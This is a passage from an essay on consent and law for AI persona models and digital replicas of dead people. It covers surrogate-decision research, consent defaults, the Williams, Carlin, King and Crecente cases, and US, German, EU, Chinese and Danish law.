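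Public figures leave far more recorded speech than most people, but those recordings do not amount to permission to synthesize their voices after death. The law review article *A Right to Be Left Dead* mentions a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, who had spent years talking on television. Its makers used a synthetic copy of his voice for lines he never spoke, without telling audiences.

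### Substituted judgement

When a person has left no instructions, someone else has to work out what they would have said. Doctors have long faced this problem, because many patients are unconscious or confused when a decision is due. Doctors then ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, for a substituted judgement, meaning the choice the patient would have made, even if the surrogate would choose differently. This standard is attractive because it keeps the decision as close as possible to the patient, but it works only as well as surrogates can predict what the patient would have chosen.

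In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) found 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment wishes, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Their follow-up article, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explains the method. Researchers described a situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked patients which treatments they would want. They separately asked each surrogate to predict the patient's answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

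Later work has found much the same. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% across the studies it tabulates, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. A few of those studies found that discussion helped. But *I Wish I Knew*, an article on older couples, concludes from the wider evidence that planning and talking do not easily improve what partners know about each other's wishes.

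Even these percentages may overstate how well surrogates know a patient's wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers asked whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted the answer with 96% accuracy. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always answered "yes" would have done slightly better. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it was 0.18. When the question was whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial, on which people were more divided, kappa was −0.02. These results suggest that surrogates know less about the individual patient's wishes than about what most people want.

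Surrogates misjudge their partner's wishes partly because they cannot entirely put their own aside. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates had this difficulty even though they believed they should follow their partner's wishes. Some errors may also come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept.

Nobody has measured how well relatives predict a dead person's view of persona models, but they are probably less accurate about this than about medical treatment. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 16 medical studies concerned treatment to save or sustain life, which families sometimes discuss, whereas few families have discussed chatbots. The person judging also often wants the product. The daughter who longs for an apology would have to decide whether her mother would have allowed a simulation that might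 provide one.

Inferring a dead person's wishes can still be useful, especially from conduct close to the question. If a woman refused to be filmed, hated being quoted and once asked a friend to return her letters, that is fairly good evidence that she wouldn't have wanted a model to speak as her. A general trait such as generosity is much weaker evidence. Relatives should be especially wary of reasoning that "she would have wanted me to be happy", because that is true of most mothers and would justify almost anything, including things she had expressly forbidden.

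Shalowitz and colleagues also suggest that relying on relatives may have benefits that don't depend on accuracy. For example, it may spare a family the insult of having a stranger decide. That would be a good reason to let relatives decide, but it would rest on the family's own claim and wouldn't show that the decision was the dead person's.

### When the person said nothing

Somebody has to set a default for people who left neither instructions nor good evidence of their wishes. An opt-in rule allows a simulation only if the person agreed, while an opt-out rule lets anybody with the material make one unless the person refused.

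Iwasaki tested how much the dead person's decision matters to the public by surveying 222 American adults in August 2023. Participants read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, audio and images, without knowing what she would have thought. Only 11% found this socially acceptable, and 27% did when they learned that her parents agreed. Iwasaki then told a randomly chosen half that Catherine had consented while alive, and the other half that she had refused. Acceptance was 58% in the first group and 3% in the second.

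The effect is large, but the survey had no group that learned nothing new, so it can compare consent with refusal but not either one with continued silence. Participants also answered the same question twice within a few minutes, which may have led some to think they were supposed to change their answer. A quarter of those who read about Catherine's consent still found the simulation unacceptable, so they must have had other objections.

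Iwasaki also asked participants to imagine being Catherine. About 59% would have refused and 28% would have agreed. When they imagined being her parents, only 17% would have agreed. People were more cautious when deciding for an imagined child than for themselves, which is a small reason to be wary of substituted judgement.

Based on these answers and a simple model, Iwasaki tentatively favours an opt-in rule. Let *b* be the value to a person of being simulated, which is negative for someone who hates the idea, and let *e* be the effort of recording a wish. Under opt-in, people give permission only if *b* is greater than *e*. Under opt-out, they refuse only if *b* is less than −*e*. Everyone in between stays silent under either rule, so the default applies to them. If most people dislike the idea, opt-in protects those who mildly object and saves those who strongly object the effort of refusing.

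In the model, a large enough benefit to relatives can make opt-out preferable. Iwasaki thinks this unlikely, because relatives who respect a person's wishes would get little pleasure from a simulation the person didn't want. The daughter in the invented family shows how that assumption can fail. The model also assumes that people who stay silent have chosen to do so after weighing the trouble of speaking up, but someone who died in 2005 made no such choice.

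Newer evidence complicates the case for opt-in. *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* reports a nationwide American survey in which respondents broadly supported educational uses and family-controlled memorials, but overwhelmingly rejected commercial or political uses, even by relatives. Iwasaki's participants may have been more hostile partly because they read about friends and an android. The paper proposes that courts presume the dead person's permission for family memorials and education unless there is evidence against it, and require explicit consent for everything else. Under this proposal, Joaquin Oliver's parents could have kept a private avatar of their son but not sent it to Congress.

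Commercial polls are weaker evidence, but they also suggest that people are divided. TechRadar reported on a survey for the company EduBrain in which one in three millennials and one in four members of Generation Z wanted to preserve themselves with AI. Now Toronto reported on a poll by Willful, an estate-planning company, in which 76% of respondents in Ontario did not want their partner turned into a griefbot and 6% wanted to use one.

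The best argument for a permissive default is that families have always decided what to do with the letters and photographs of people who left no instructions. A strict rule would also exclude the large minority who would have agreed, including those who died too early to say so. But building a model against someone's wishes is harder to undo than failing to build one they would have allowed. A family that waits and then finds a note giving permission can still build the model, provided it kept the material. If it has already built the model when it finds a refusal, deleting the model won't undo the conversations people have had with it.

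A default could also depend on what the model does, but neither survey's published summary addresses this. If the dead person never said what they wanted, it seems reasonable to let close family search and replay what the person really said, and perhaps to let a model describe the person from those records. A model should invent first-person speech only if there is some positive sign that the person would have accepted it. The word "memorial" doesn't distinguish these uses, since the daughter could sincerely call her chatbot a memorial too.

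### Robin Williams's restriction

The actor Robin Williams, who died in August 2014, left unusually detailed instructions about his image. According to *Robin Williams’ Publicity Rights* (2015), his trust gave the rights to his name, likeness, signature and photographs to the Windfall Foundation, a charity he created. For 25 years after his death, nobody may use his image in advertisements or as a hologram in films and television. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Williams’ kids and wife continue the fight in San Francisco Superior Court* describes the ban as covering all commercial use. When it ends in 2039, the foundation, not the family, may exploit the rights for the remaining 45 years of protection under California law.

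In October 2025 Robin Williams' daughter Zelda wrote on Instagram, "Please, just stop sending me AI videos of Dad" (Smith, 2025). She said that it was not what he would want and asked people to stop doing this "to him and to me" (TheWrap, *Robin Williams’ Daughter Begs Fans to Stop Sending Her AI Videos*). In August 2026 his three children reopened his Instagram account as a place to honour him (Jucan, 2026, *Copiii regretatului Robin Williams denunță ce se întâmplă pe internet*). The following month Zelda objected to a supposed "private video" in which a synthetic Williams talked about conspiracies (Martinez, *Robin Williams’ Daughter Zelda Calls Out Another AI Video of Actor*).

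The videos may go against what Williams wanted, but his instructions don't quite establish it. He refused commercial use for a fixed period, and the restriction, as described, does not mention a fan making a free clip and sending it to his daughter. His motive is also uncertain, since the trust sought a charitable tax deduction as well. The restriction is still decent evidence that he cared about control of his image, and holograms are similar to AI video. His daughter's view of his wishes adds to that evidence, although, as is usual for a surrogate, she has strong feelings of her own.

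Her other claim is about her own wishes, so it requires no inference about her father's. She does not want to see the videos, and people who send them to her wrong her whatever he thought. The two claims could support different conclusions in 2039. If the foundation then licensed a digital Williams for a film, it would be using a power he deliberately gave it, and his children might hate the result. They could object on their own behalf, but it would be harder for them to say that he had refused.

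### Kafka's papers

Franz Kafka died in 1924, leaving notes that asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, diaries and letters unread. Brod published *The Trial* the next year, and *The Castle* and *Amerika* soon after. Few readers wish he had obeyed. If Brod's disobedience was excusable, the daughter might hope that hers is too.

Brod gave an excuse in his postscript to *The Trial*. He wrote that he had told Kafka to his face that he would not burn anything, and that Kafka should have chosen another executor if he was wholly serious. On this account, Brod broke no promise, and Kafka's wish was less settled than his notes suggest. A similar excuse could apply to a persona model if the person it simulates kept wavering. The daughter can't use this excuse, because her mother signed a letter that carefully separated what she allowed from what she forbade.

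Most readers probably care more about the novels. Burning them would have destroyed great works for good, while keeping them left every later choice open. This argument relies partly on hindsight, since we don't hear about executors who ignored such a request and saved dull manuscripts. But even if the value of the books excuses Brod, he was saving work that Kafka had already written. A persona model saves nothing, because the mother's messages survive whether or not anyone trains a chatbot on them, and the chatbot's sentences are not hers. A closer comparison would be Brod writing a fourth novel and publishing it under Kafka's name.

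The closer parallel to Brod's case is a mother who asks her daughter to delete all her messages. A daughter who kept them could reasonably cite Brod as a precedent, but her excuse would be weaker than his, because private messages are more like Kafka's letters than his novels. Kafka's letters to Milena Jesenská and Felice Bauer were published decades after his death, and a reader who is grateful for *The Trial* can still feel uneasy about reading them. Persona models of ordinary people rely mostly on this kind of private writing.

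### Should the dead rule the living?

An older objection to following any prior wishes, however clear, is that the dead do not have to live with the results of their instructions and can't revise them when circumstances change. Thomas Jefferson thought that a "dead hand" reaching far beyond a person's life would harm the living too much. *A Right to Be Left Dead* builds on this tradition and supports only a narrow right against unauthorised reanimation, which gives way to critical interests of the living. It also notes that American law lets the dignity and privacy interests of the dead fade with time, which allows the public to reassess presidents and pop stars as new evidence appears.

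The objection is strongest against demands to be simulated. Suppose a father's will told his children to keep his avatar running, pay the subscription and talk with it every Sunday. He would be taking up their time and money, and perhaps prolonging their grief, for a purpose they might not share. His wish gives them a reason to consider doing this, but hardly a duty to do it. Respecting a refusal is usually much less of a burden. If he had refused to be simulated, his children would still have his letters, photographs and recordings, and their own memories, which is more than almost any earlier generation had.

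Whether a dead person's instruction is a refusal or a demand depends on how much other people lose by following it and whether they can recover it, not on the wording. "Let nobody read my papers" sounds like a refusal, but Kafka turned it into a demand by asking Brod to destroy them. A ban on chatbots takes about as little from other people as an instruction from the dead can, while a wish to delete every trace takes far more, and permanently.

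The daughter loses a conversation that she badly wants, and that loss is real even if it is small. But it is hard to think of a critical interest that only invented first-person speech could serve. If she needs facts about an inherited illness or a missing document, a search tool can look for them in the messages without impersonating anyone. The persona model adds only the experience of her mother seeming to answer. That experience can matter a great deal, but her mother had a right to an opinion about it and expressed one.

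A refusal binds less as time passes, though it is hard to say how fast. Williams chose 25 years for his own refusal. A refusal protects a person's standing among those who knew them, and after a century none of those people are alive. A great-great-grandchild who makes a model for a family history is less to blame than a daughter who makes one the week after the funeral.

### Asking the simulation

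A persona model's answers can't establish that the dead person consented to being simulated. Suppose the daughter builds the chatbot, asks whether her mother minds, and plans to delete it if the answer is yes. Consent is supposed to settle whether the software may speak for her mother, so counting the software's answer as consent is circular. To get an answer, the daughter would also have to do what the answer was meant to authorise.

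The answer may still be useful as a prediction. In medicine, some researchers propose a comparable tool, the patient preference predictor, an algorithm that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. Those 21 wanted surrogates to decide how to use the estimate, and nobody proposed treating it as the patient's own consent. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient.

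Researchers could test persona models the way they tested human surrogates. They could build models of living volunteers from old messages, ask the models which kinds of simulation the volunteers would accept, and compare the answers with what the volunteers say. The models would have to work without seeing the volunteers' views on the subject. If they predicted those views better than the volunteers' relatives did, and better than guessing "no" for everyone on the assumption that most people refuse, they would be useful evidence about people who left no record of their wishes. Even then, a prediction could help only where the person's wishes were unknown. The mother did make her wishes known, so if the chatbot says she would approve of it, it is most likely wrong.

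## The estate: what heirs and executors may decide

The mother can no longer refuse the company's offer herself, so her son will answer it as executor. American law mostly leaves such decisions to whoever inherits, without requiring them to follow the dead person's wishes.

### Income, duty and guardianship

"The estate's interests" may mean the money heirs can earn, the executor's legal duties, or the protection of the dead person's memory.

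A dead person's likeness can bring in income long after the death. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, filmmakers cast a digital replica of James Dean in a film in 2019, 64 years after he died. His relatives had agreed to it, but Dean, who died at 24, almost certainly had no view on digital replicas.

An executor is a fiduciary, someone who must manage property for the benefit of others. He collects what the dead person owned, pays the debts and taxes, and hands the rest to the people named in the will, or to the relatives the law selects if there is no will. A famous name can be part of that property. In 2021 the US Tax Court decided, for estate tax purposes, that Michael Jackson's name and likeness were worth $4.15 million when he died. The executor has to obey a binding restriction in a will, but a wish in a private letter often gives him only a moral reason to follow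 it. Once he has distributed the property, his job ends and the new owners decide what to do with it.

Guarding a dead person's memory is mostly an informal role that relatives take on without being appointed, and they may own none of the rights to the person's image. Zelda Williams, for example, asked people to stop making videos of her father, who had left the commercial rights to his image to a foundation.

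Suppose a singer who always refused to do advertising dies in debt, and a brewery offers $200,000 for a jingle in her cloned voice. Her son wants the money, but her sister is appalled. The executor may agree with the sister and still feel bound to accept, because he has no other money to pay the singer's creditors. If the singer had left no debts and the heirs all wanted to refuse, he could refuse too.

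### The right of publicity in three states

The right of publicity is the right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. In the United States it comes mainly from state law, and not every state extends it beyond death. *The Wonder of Two*, a University of Chicago Law Review article, explains why a Tennessee court let Elvis Presley's right pass to his heirs. Presley had owned the right while he lived and it was worth money, so the court treated it like his land or investments. On this reasoning, the heirs inherit Presley's power to allow or refuse such use, but not his reasons for using that power.

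California's law originally dealt with merchandise and advertising, and exempted most entertainment. *AB 1836* (2024) added a rule for digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of someone's voice or appearance. Anyone who puts an unauthorised replica of a dead person the law covers in a film or sound recording now owes at least $10,000, unless an exemption applies.

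New York had no post-mortem right of publicity until 2021. The law as set out in the New York State Senate's *Right of publicity* (2022) covered replicas of dead performers only in scripted works and live music, and a clear disclaimer was a defence for scripted works. In *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa noted that this left a gap, because AI can also improvise dialogue that nobody has scripted. The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) removed the word "scripted" and the disclaimer defence, though people who use a replica are now liable only if they know it is unauthorised. The law firm MSK dates the change to December 11, 2025.

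Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act added voices to the state's 1984 law on publicity rights. The governor signed it on March 21, 2024, according to Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*. Heirs inherit these rights even if the person never made money from them, according to the marked-up statute in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024). Shearman's *Tennessee Snatches Voice From Jaws of Artificial Intelligence* covers who may authorise a use after death, and Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* covers the exemptions.

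| | California, Civil Code 3344.1 | New York, Civil Rights Law 50-f | Tennessee, ELVIS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | The same, if they had their permanent home in New York; for digital replicas, people who regularly performed for gain or a living | Every individual |
| How long after death | 70 years | 40 years | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use |
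| Who may consent | Whoever received the right by contract, trust or will; otherwise close family holding more than half of it | Whoever received it by contract, trust or will; otherwise heirs holding at least 51% | Executor or administrator, heirs, or people named in the will |
| Main exemptions for replicas | News; criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; biography and documentary, unless the result passes for an authentic recording; fleeting use | News and political works; criticism, satire and parody; biography and documentary; incidental use | Comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, within limits |
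| Source | California Legislature | New York State Senate | Right of Publicity Roadmap, Shearman, Wilson Sonsini |

The person's last home usually determines which law applies. Ochoa explains that a federal appeals court has read California's rules to require the law of the place where the dead person was domiciled. New York's statute excludes everyone who died before May 29, 2021, so it does not protect Marilyn Monroe, who was domiciled in New York. Ochoa also found it unclear whether the statute's 40-year limit applied to digital replicas, because it mentions only "personalities" and not "performers". The 2025 amendment did not change that wording.

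Heirs in California and New York also have to register their claim with the state, and they cannot recover damages for anything that happened before they registered. A company that manages dead celebrities' rights will know this, but a grieving family may never hear of it.

For persona models, the definition of a digital replica matters more than any of these details. In both California and New York, a replica must have a recognisable voice or visual likeness. The chatbot the daughter wants to make would imitate her mother's jokes and spelling only in plain text, so the new replica rules don't cover it, however accurate the imitation.

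### The federal bill

At the start of December 2026, Congress was still considering the NO FAKES Act, a national rule that would cover everyone's voice and appearance. Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026. *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (Galindo, 2026) reports that Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, appealed to Congress on November 21 to pass it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

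Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, the right over a person's voice and likeness lasts ten years after death. The holder can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing recent authorised public use of the voice or likeness. A licence that a person grants while alive can last no more than ten years and must describe the intended uses in reasonable detail, whereas the clause on licences that heirs grant after the death requires only writing and a signature. A committee has since replaced this text, so the details may differ in any final law.

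The renewal rule can work against a woman who hated the idea of a synthetic double. If her family respects her wishes by licensing nothing, it may lose the right after ten years, whereas a family that regularly sells her voice can keep the right for seventy. Tennessee's law works in a similar way, and according to Right of Publicity Roadmap, the right there might last indefinitely while commercial use continues. Musicians' heirs can keep the right more easily than a private family with no recordings on sale, because the text in AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* counts a sound recording that is still commercially available as use.

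### Who gets the messages

Publicity rights don't give anyone the emails and texts from which to build a persona model. An executor who wants them must usually ask the companies that store them, under the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA), a model law that most states have adopted. Peacock, in *When the Dead Text Back*, sets out its three tiers:

1. The company may offer an online tool in which users choose who can manage their account after death. Google's Inactive Account Manager is an example. A choice made there overrides the will.
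2. If the user made no such choice, the will or other estate papers decide.
3. If those don't address the question either, the company's terms of service decide.

Peacock points out that most Americans die without a will, so many of them fall under the third tier, whose terms few people read. The act also restricts access to messages more than to other digital property. An executor can take control of a dead person's digital currency but generally cannot read their emails unless that person had consented.

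Under the uniform act, consent can come from a written record other than a will, so the mother's letter might help her son obtain recordings she kept online. The letter never mentions her emails, so it would be harder to read as consent to hand those over. The act also bars an executor from using his access to impersonate the account holder. Its drafters were probably thinking of someone who logs in and writes as the dead person, and it is unclear whether using a persona model counts as impersonation. An executor should consider that risk before feeding a woman's emails into software that then writes "I miss you" as her.

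None of this restrains the daughter, who has her own copies. Victoria Haneman, a law professor whose work Peacock draws on, proposes letting a fiduciary have the dead person's data deleted within twelve months. This would give an executor a practical way to carry out a refusal, but the executor would have to want to use it.

Lawful possession of old photographs and recordings does not settle what their owner may make from them. Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School called the area "deeply unsettled terrain" at an October 2026 event described in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026).

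### Two famous estates

On January 9, 2024, the comedy podcast *Dudesy* released an hour-long special called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. An introduction described the performance as an impersonation, and then a synthetic version of the voice of Carlin, who died in 2008, performed new jokes. His daughter Kelly objected publicly, and on January 25 the estate sued the podcast's makers in federal court in California for copyright infringement and violation of Carlin's publicity rights. A spokesperson for the podcast then said that one of its hosts, Chad Kultgen, had written the whole script.

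The parties settled on April 2, 2024. The makers agreed to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval. Because they settled, no court decided whether California's old exemption for entertainment would have protected the makers. AB 1836 became law later that year and would give the estate a stronger claim today, although the makers could still argue that the special was satire. Kelly Carlin's objection was about her father's art, and the estate seems to have acted on his behalf. But the settlement allows another synthetic special if the estate approves one.

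The estate of Martin Luther King Jr. got OpenAI to pause videos of him without suing. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched on September 30, 2025, restricted videos of living public figures who had not agreed to appear but allowed videos of historical figures. Users soon made crude and racist videos of King, and his daughter Bernice asked people to stop. OpenAI and the estate announced the pause on October 16. OpenAI also said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block their likenesses.

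King's heirs had some legal support. In 1982, in a case about plastic busts of King, the Georgia Supreme Court held that the right of publicity survives death even if the person never used it commercially. Nobody tested how that right applies to AI videos, and OpenAI may have been more worried about its reputation than about the law. Either way, OpenAI set a policy for many other dead people by negotiating with one well-known family.

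### Jennifer Ann Crecente

In October 2024 Drew Crecente discovered that someone had made a Character.AI chatbot with the name and photograph of his daughter, Jennifer Ann, without asking her family. An ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was in high school. The chatbot's profile described her as a lively journalist who covered technology and video games.

The three state laws would have given her father little help, even if she had lived in the right state. In California he would have had to show that her name or picture had commercial value at her death or because of it, which is difficult for a private teenager. New York's statute excludes anyone who died in 2006. Tennessee's covers everyone, but her first ten years of protection would have ended in 2016, and a family that had never used her picture commercially could not have extended them. The chatbot also wrote text under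 an existing photograph, so it probably wasn't a digital replica.

Other areas of law offer no obvious substitute. The right to privacy ends at death, as Peacock notes, and protection against defamation generally does too. Her father could have sued over his own distress, but such claims are hard to win in American courts, which usually require outrageous conduct that was intended to cause distress or recklessly risked it. Whoever made the chatbot may not have known that he existed, which would make intent or recklessness harder to prove.

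His recourse was to complain to Character.AI, which removed the chatbot, citing its policy against impersonation. This was quick and cost him no legal fees, but it depended on a rule that the company had chosen and could change. He also had to find the chatbot first.

### When heirs agree to what the dead person refused

The families in these disputes tried to stop something, but whoever can withhold consent can also give it. California's statute lists who may consent after a death and does not require them to consider what the dead person wanted. Under the New York State Senate's text, when someone leaves no will, heirs who hold 51% of the right must share the proceeds fairly with the other owners and treat them in good faith. They have no such duty to the dead person. If most of a comedian's heirs licensed a new special, his known disgust at the idea would not by itself invalidate the contract.

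The dead person may never have meant to give anyone this power. In both states, a clause that leaves someone the rest of a person's property also leaves them the publicity right. A woman who left "everything else" to her brother, thinking of her furniture, may also have left him the right to license her voice.

An estate can license a use that conflicts with what the person said. In February 2018, King's estate allowed the truck brand Ram to use one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement, although elsewhere in the same sermon King had criticised advertisers for persuading people to buy cars to impress their neighbours. The estate's licensing manager defended the advertisement as true to King's philosophy, while the King Center, which Bernice King runs, said it had not approved it. The advertisement used a genuine recording, but with a persona model, the estate could license an endorsement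 that King never spoke.

People who want to prevent this generally have to act while they are alive. California and New York let them transfer the right, in whole or in part, by contract, trust or will. They can give it to a trustee on terms that forbid certain uses, as Robin Williams did with his. Those terms are enforceable, but beneficiaries who would all profit from a forbidden licence have little reason to enforce them.

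Heirs should have some freedom to decide. When someone left no instructions, the relatives usually know that person better than a judge would. Somebody also has to be able to sue, and if nobody had owned Carlin's rights, nobody could have sued the makers of the special. But heirs could keep the power to stop strangers without the power to license something the person had refused in writing. American statutes mostly treat both powers as parts of one piece of property, whereas some European and Chinese rules protect the dead person more directly.

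The mother could have left her recordings to a trustee on the terms in her letter, and her son would then have had no right to give them to the company. But if she was not famous, California's statute would have given her no publicity right to put in the trust with them.

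## Laws that protect the dead person directly

In Germany, the mother's letter would limit what her son could sign, because heirs must respect a dead person's wishes when they exploit that person's identity. France, Italy, Spain and China also have rules that protect a dead person's instructions or reputation, as well as the property that passes to the heirs. Nearly all of these rules depend on a relative or a chosen representative to enforce them.

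### Where privacy and defamation law stop

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, people usually cannot sue over a lie about someone who has already died. One American court, quoted in *A Right to Be Left Dead*, reasoned that after death "there is no extant reputation to injure". Taken literally, that is wrong, since the treasurer's friend still thought him honest after he died, until a chatbot changed her mind. The court's better reason is the Epicurean one, that he is no longer there to be hurt. There are a few exceptions, such as Rhode Island, which allows claims over defamatory obituaries published within three months of the death.

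Families sometimes win claims of their own. The Supreme Court accepted that relatives have a personal stake in mourning without public intrusion in a case about a request for death-scene photographs of the White House lawyer Vince Foster. But *A Right to Be Left Dead* finds that distress claims can succeed over pictures of a death but not over embarrassing pictures of the person's life. A persona model imitates the person's life, so these cases offer a family little help.

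Trademark claims survive death because they exist to protect buyers. Bob Marley's estate could bring a claim over unauthorised merchandise because buyers might think the estate had approved it. The daughter in the invented family knows who made her chatbot, so nobody is confused in that way.

European data protection law has a similar gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives living people rights to see, correct and erase data about themselves, but Recital 27, in its preamble, excludes the data of dead people and lets member states make their own rules. The mother's messages also contain information about living people. If a company processed what she wrote about her son, he could invoke the regulation for himself but not on her behalf. His sister's purely personal use of the messages would be exempt.

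### Instructions about data in France, Italy and Spain

A 2016 French law lets people leave directives on whether companies should keep, erase or pass on their personal data after death. A directive can cover all of someone's data or only what one company holds. Accepting a company's terms of use does not count as giving it a directive, and terms that limit the right to leave directives have no effect. People can name somebody to carry out their directives. If they don't, their heirs may ask companies to comply. Without directives, heirs can still get the data they need to settle the estate, receive digital family keepsakes and have accounts closed.

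Article 2-terdecies of Italy's privacy code lets other people exercise a dead person's data rights if they have an interest of their own, act to protect that person, or have family reasons that deserve protection. A person can forbid this in advance for online services by giving the company a written statement. The refusal must be specific, free and informed, and it can't block property claims that arise from the death.

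In 2021 a Milan court interpreted "family reasons" broadly when it ordered Apple to help the parents of a young chef, killed in a car accident, recover data from his account. They hoped to use his photographs, videos and recipes for a project in his memory. Parents who wanted the same files for a persona model could describe their purpose in similar terms. The chef had left no refusal, so the court did not have to weigh one against his parents' wishes.

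Article 3 of Spain's 2018 data protection law lets relatives and heirs ask a company to give them access to a dead person's data, or to correct or erase it, unless the person expressly prohibited this. Even then, heirs can obtain data about the estate's property.

Under these laws, a written prohibition can bind the family, but mostly by stopping them from getting data from a company. It does not cover copies they already have. The laws also deal with access and erasure, whereas the mother's letter forbids a use. She could have put part of her wish into a directive under French law, telling a company not to release her messages to anyone. That would have stopped her son from getting them from the company, but it might also have withheld recordings she wanted in the archive.

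### Mephisto and the dignity of the dead

German courts protect the dead person more directly. Their leading case concerned *Mephisto*, a novel Klaus Mann published in exile in 1936. Its main character is an actor who makes his career by serving the Nazis, and readers could recognise him as Gustaf Gründgens, who had once been married to Mann's sister. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued to stop a West German publisher from bringing out the novel, and won.

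In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court let the ban stand, with its judges split three to three. The court held that the general right of personality, which protects people's control over how others portray them, ends at death because only a living person can hold it. But the German constitution obliges the state to protect human dignity, and that duty continues after death. Other people may not degrade the dead or grossly distort what they made of their lives. The court also accepted that the need for protection declines as memory of the person fades. Another publisher issued *Mephisto* in 1981, and nobody stopped it.

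In *Mephisto*, the lower courts objected to Mann's combination of a recognisable man with invented, degrading conduct. A persona model also combines recognisable traits with invented material. If a company published the treasurer's false confession, his relatives would have a serious argument for asking a German court to stop it, though German courts do not award compensation for injury to a dead person's dignity. An invented apology from a mother to her daughter is a much weaker case because, even if it is false, it hardly degrades the mother and nobody else hears it.

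The two dissenting judges in *Mephisto* argued that a novel is fiction and that courts should not treat it as a failed biography. The maker of a satirical chatbot could make the same argument. It is less convincing for a memorial product that a company advertises as a way to talk with one's actual father.

### Marlene Dietrich and the wishes that bind heirs

After Marlene Dietrich died in 1992, the producer of a musical about her life let companies, including a carmaker that sold a special "Marlene" model, use her name and picture. Her daughter and heir, Maria Riva, sued. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that the commercial side of the right of personality passes to the heirs, who can claim damages when others exploit it without permission.

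These powers resemble those under American publicity law, but the court added that heirs may exercise them only in line with the dead person's express or presumed will. A German heir therefore holds the right somewhat as a trustee would, even if he keeps the profits, while an heir in California owns it and can use it as he likes.

In the case of the company's offer, the ruling would treat the mother's letter as her express will. Her son could license a product that plays the recordings, but he would have no authority to license new sentences in her voice. The brewery's offer for a jingle from the dead singer is harder to judge because she left no instructions about synthetic voices, but her refusal of all advertising throughout her career is strong evidence of her presumed will. James Dean left no refusal and did nothing closely related to the question, so a court would have to guess what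 he would have thought of a digital replica.

The rule's main weakness is that someone has to guess what the dead person would have wanted. The person guessing is often an heir who stands to gain, and studies of medical surrogates suggest that even disinterested relatives often guess wrong. A court could ask for evidence from the dead person's own conduct and refuse to infer permission from silence, but the Dietrich ruling does not require exactly that.

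The rule also provides little guidance on private use. The daughter isn't selling anything, so she can argue that she isn't exercising a commercial right. The company that charges her a subscription has a weaker case because it makes money from her mother's identity. How a German court would divide responsibility between them is uncertain.

In a 2006 case about the actor Klaus Kinski, the Federal Court of Justice held that the commercial right lasts only ten years after death. Protection of dignity can last longer, but it covers only serious attacks, so after ten years it becomes hard to challenge a licence that the person would merely have disliked.

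German heirs can get the material for a simulation more easily than American heirs can. In 2018 the same court ruled that the parents of a 15-year-old girl who had died under a train inherited her contract with Facebook and could read her messages, which they hoped would show whether she had killed herself. The court did not consider whether they could train a chatbot on the messages. The main obstacle for an American family is getting the messages, while a German family is more likely to be limited in what it may do with them.

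### China's family claims

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, covers a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains. If someone violates any of these, the spouse, children and parents may sue. Other close relatives may sue only if there is no spouse or child and the parents are dead. Unlike California's statute, the article does not require the dead person to have had any commercial value. The parents of an unknown teenager could therefore rely on it, as could Qiao Renliang's parents against the strangers who circulated synthetic videos of him.

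The article names the people who may sue but does not require them to follow what the dead person wanted. If the whole family likes a persona model that the person would have hated, nobody is left to sue. China's Personal Information Protection Law gives more weight to the person's own wishes. It lets close relatives view, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise while alive. As in Spain, this provision controls only what relatives can get from a company.

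### Denmark's bill on digital imitations

Denmark's government wants to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on October 8, 2026, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), and hoped it would take effect at the new year. At the start of December 2026, it was still a bill. In January, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had expected the changes to apply from July, a target the government missed.

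The draft that the European Parliamentary Research Service described provides protection for 50 years after death. A 2025 draft published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, set the same term for imitations of a performer's work. The protection is enforced mainly through the EU's Digital Services Act, which has procedures for reporting illegal content to online platforms and getting it removed. These procedures would suit someone like Zelda Williams, who wants videos gone quickly and may not know who made them.

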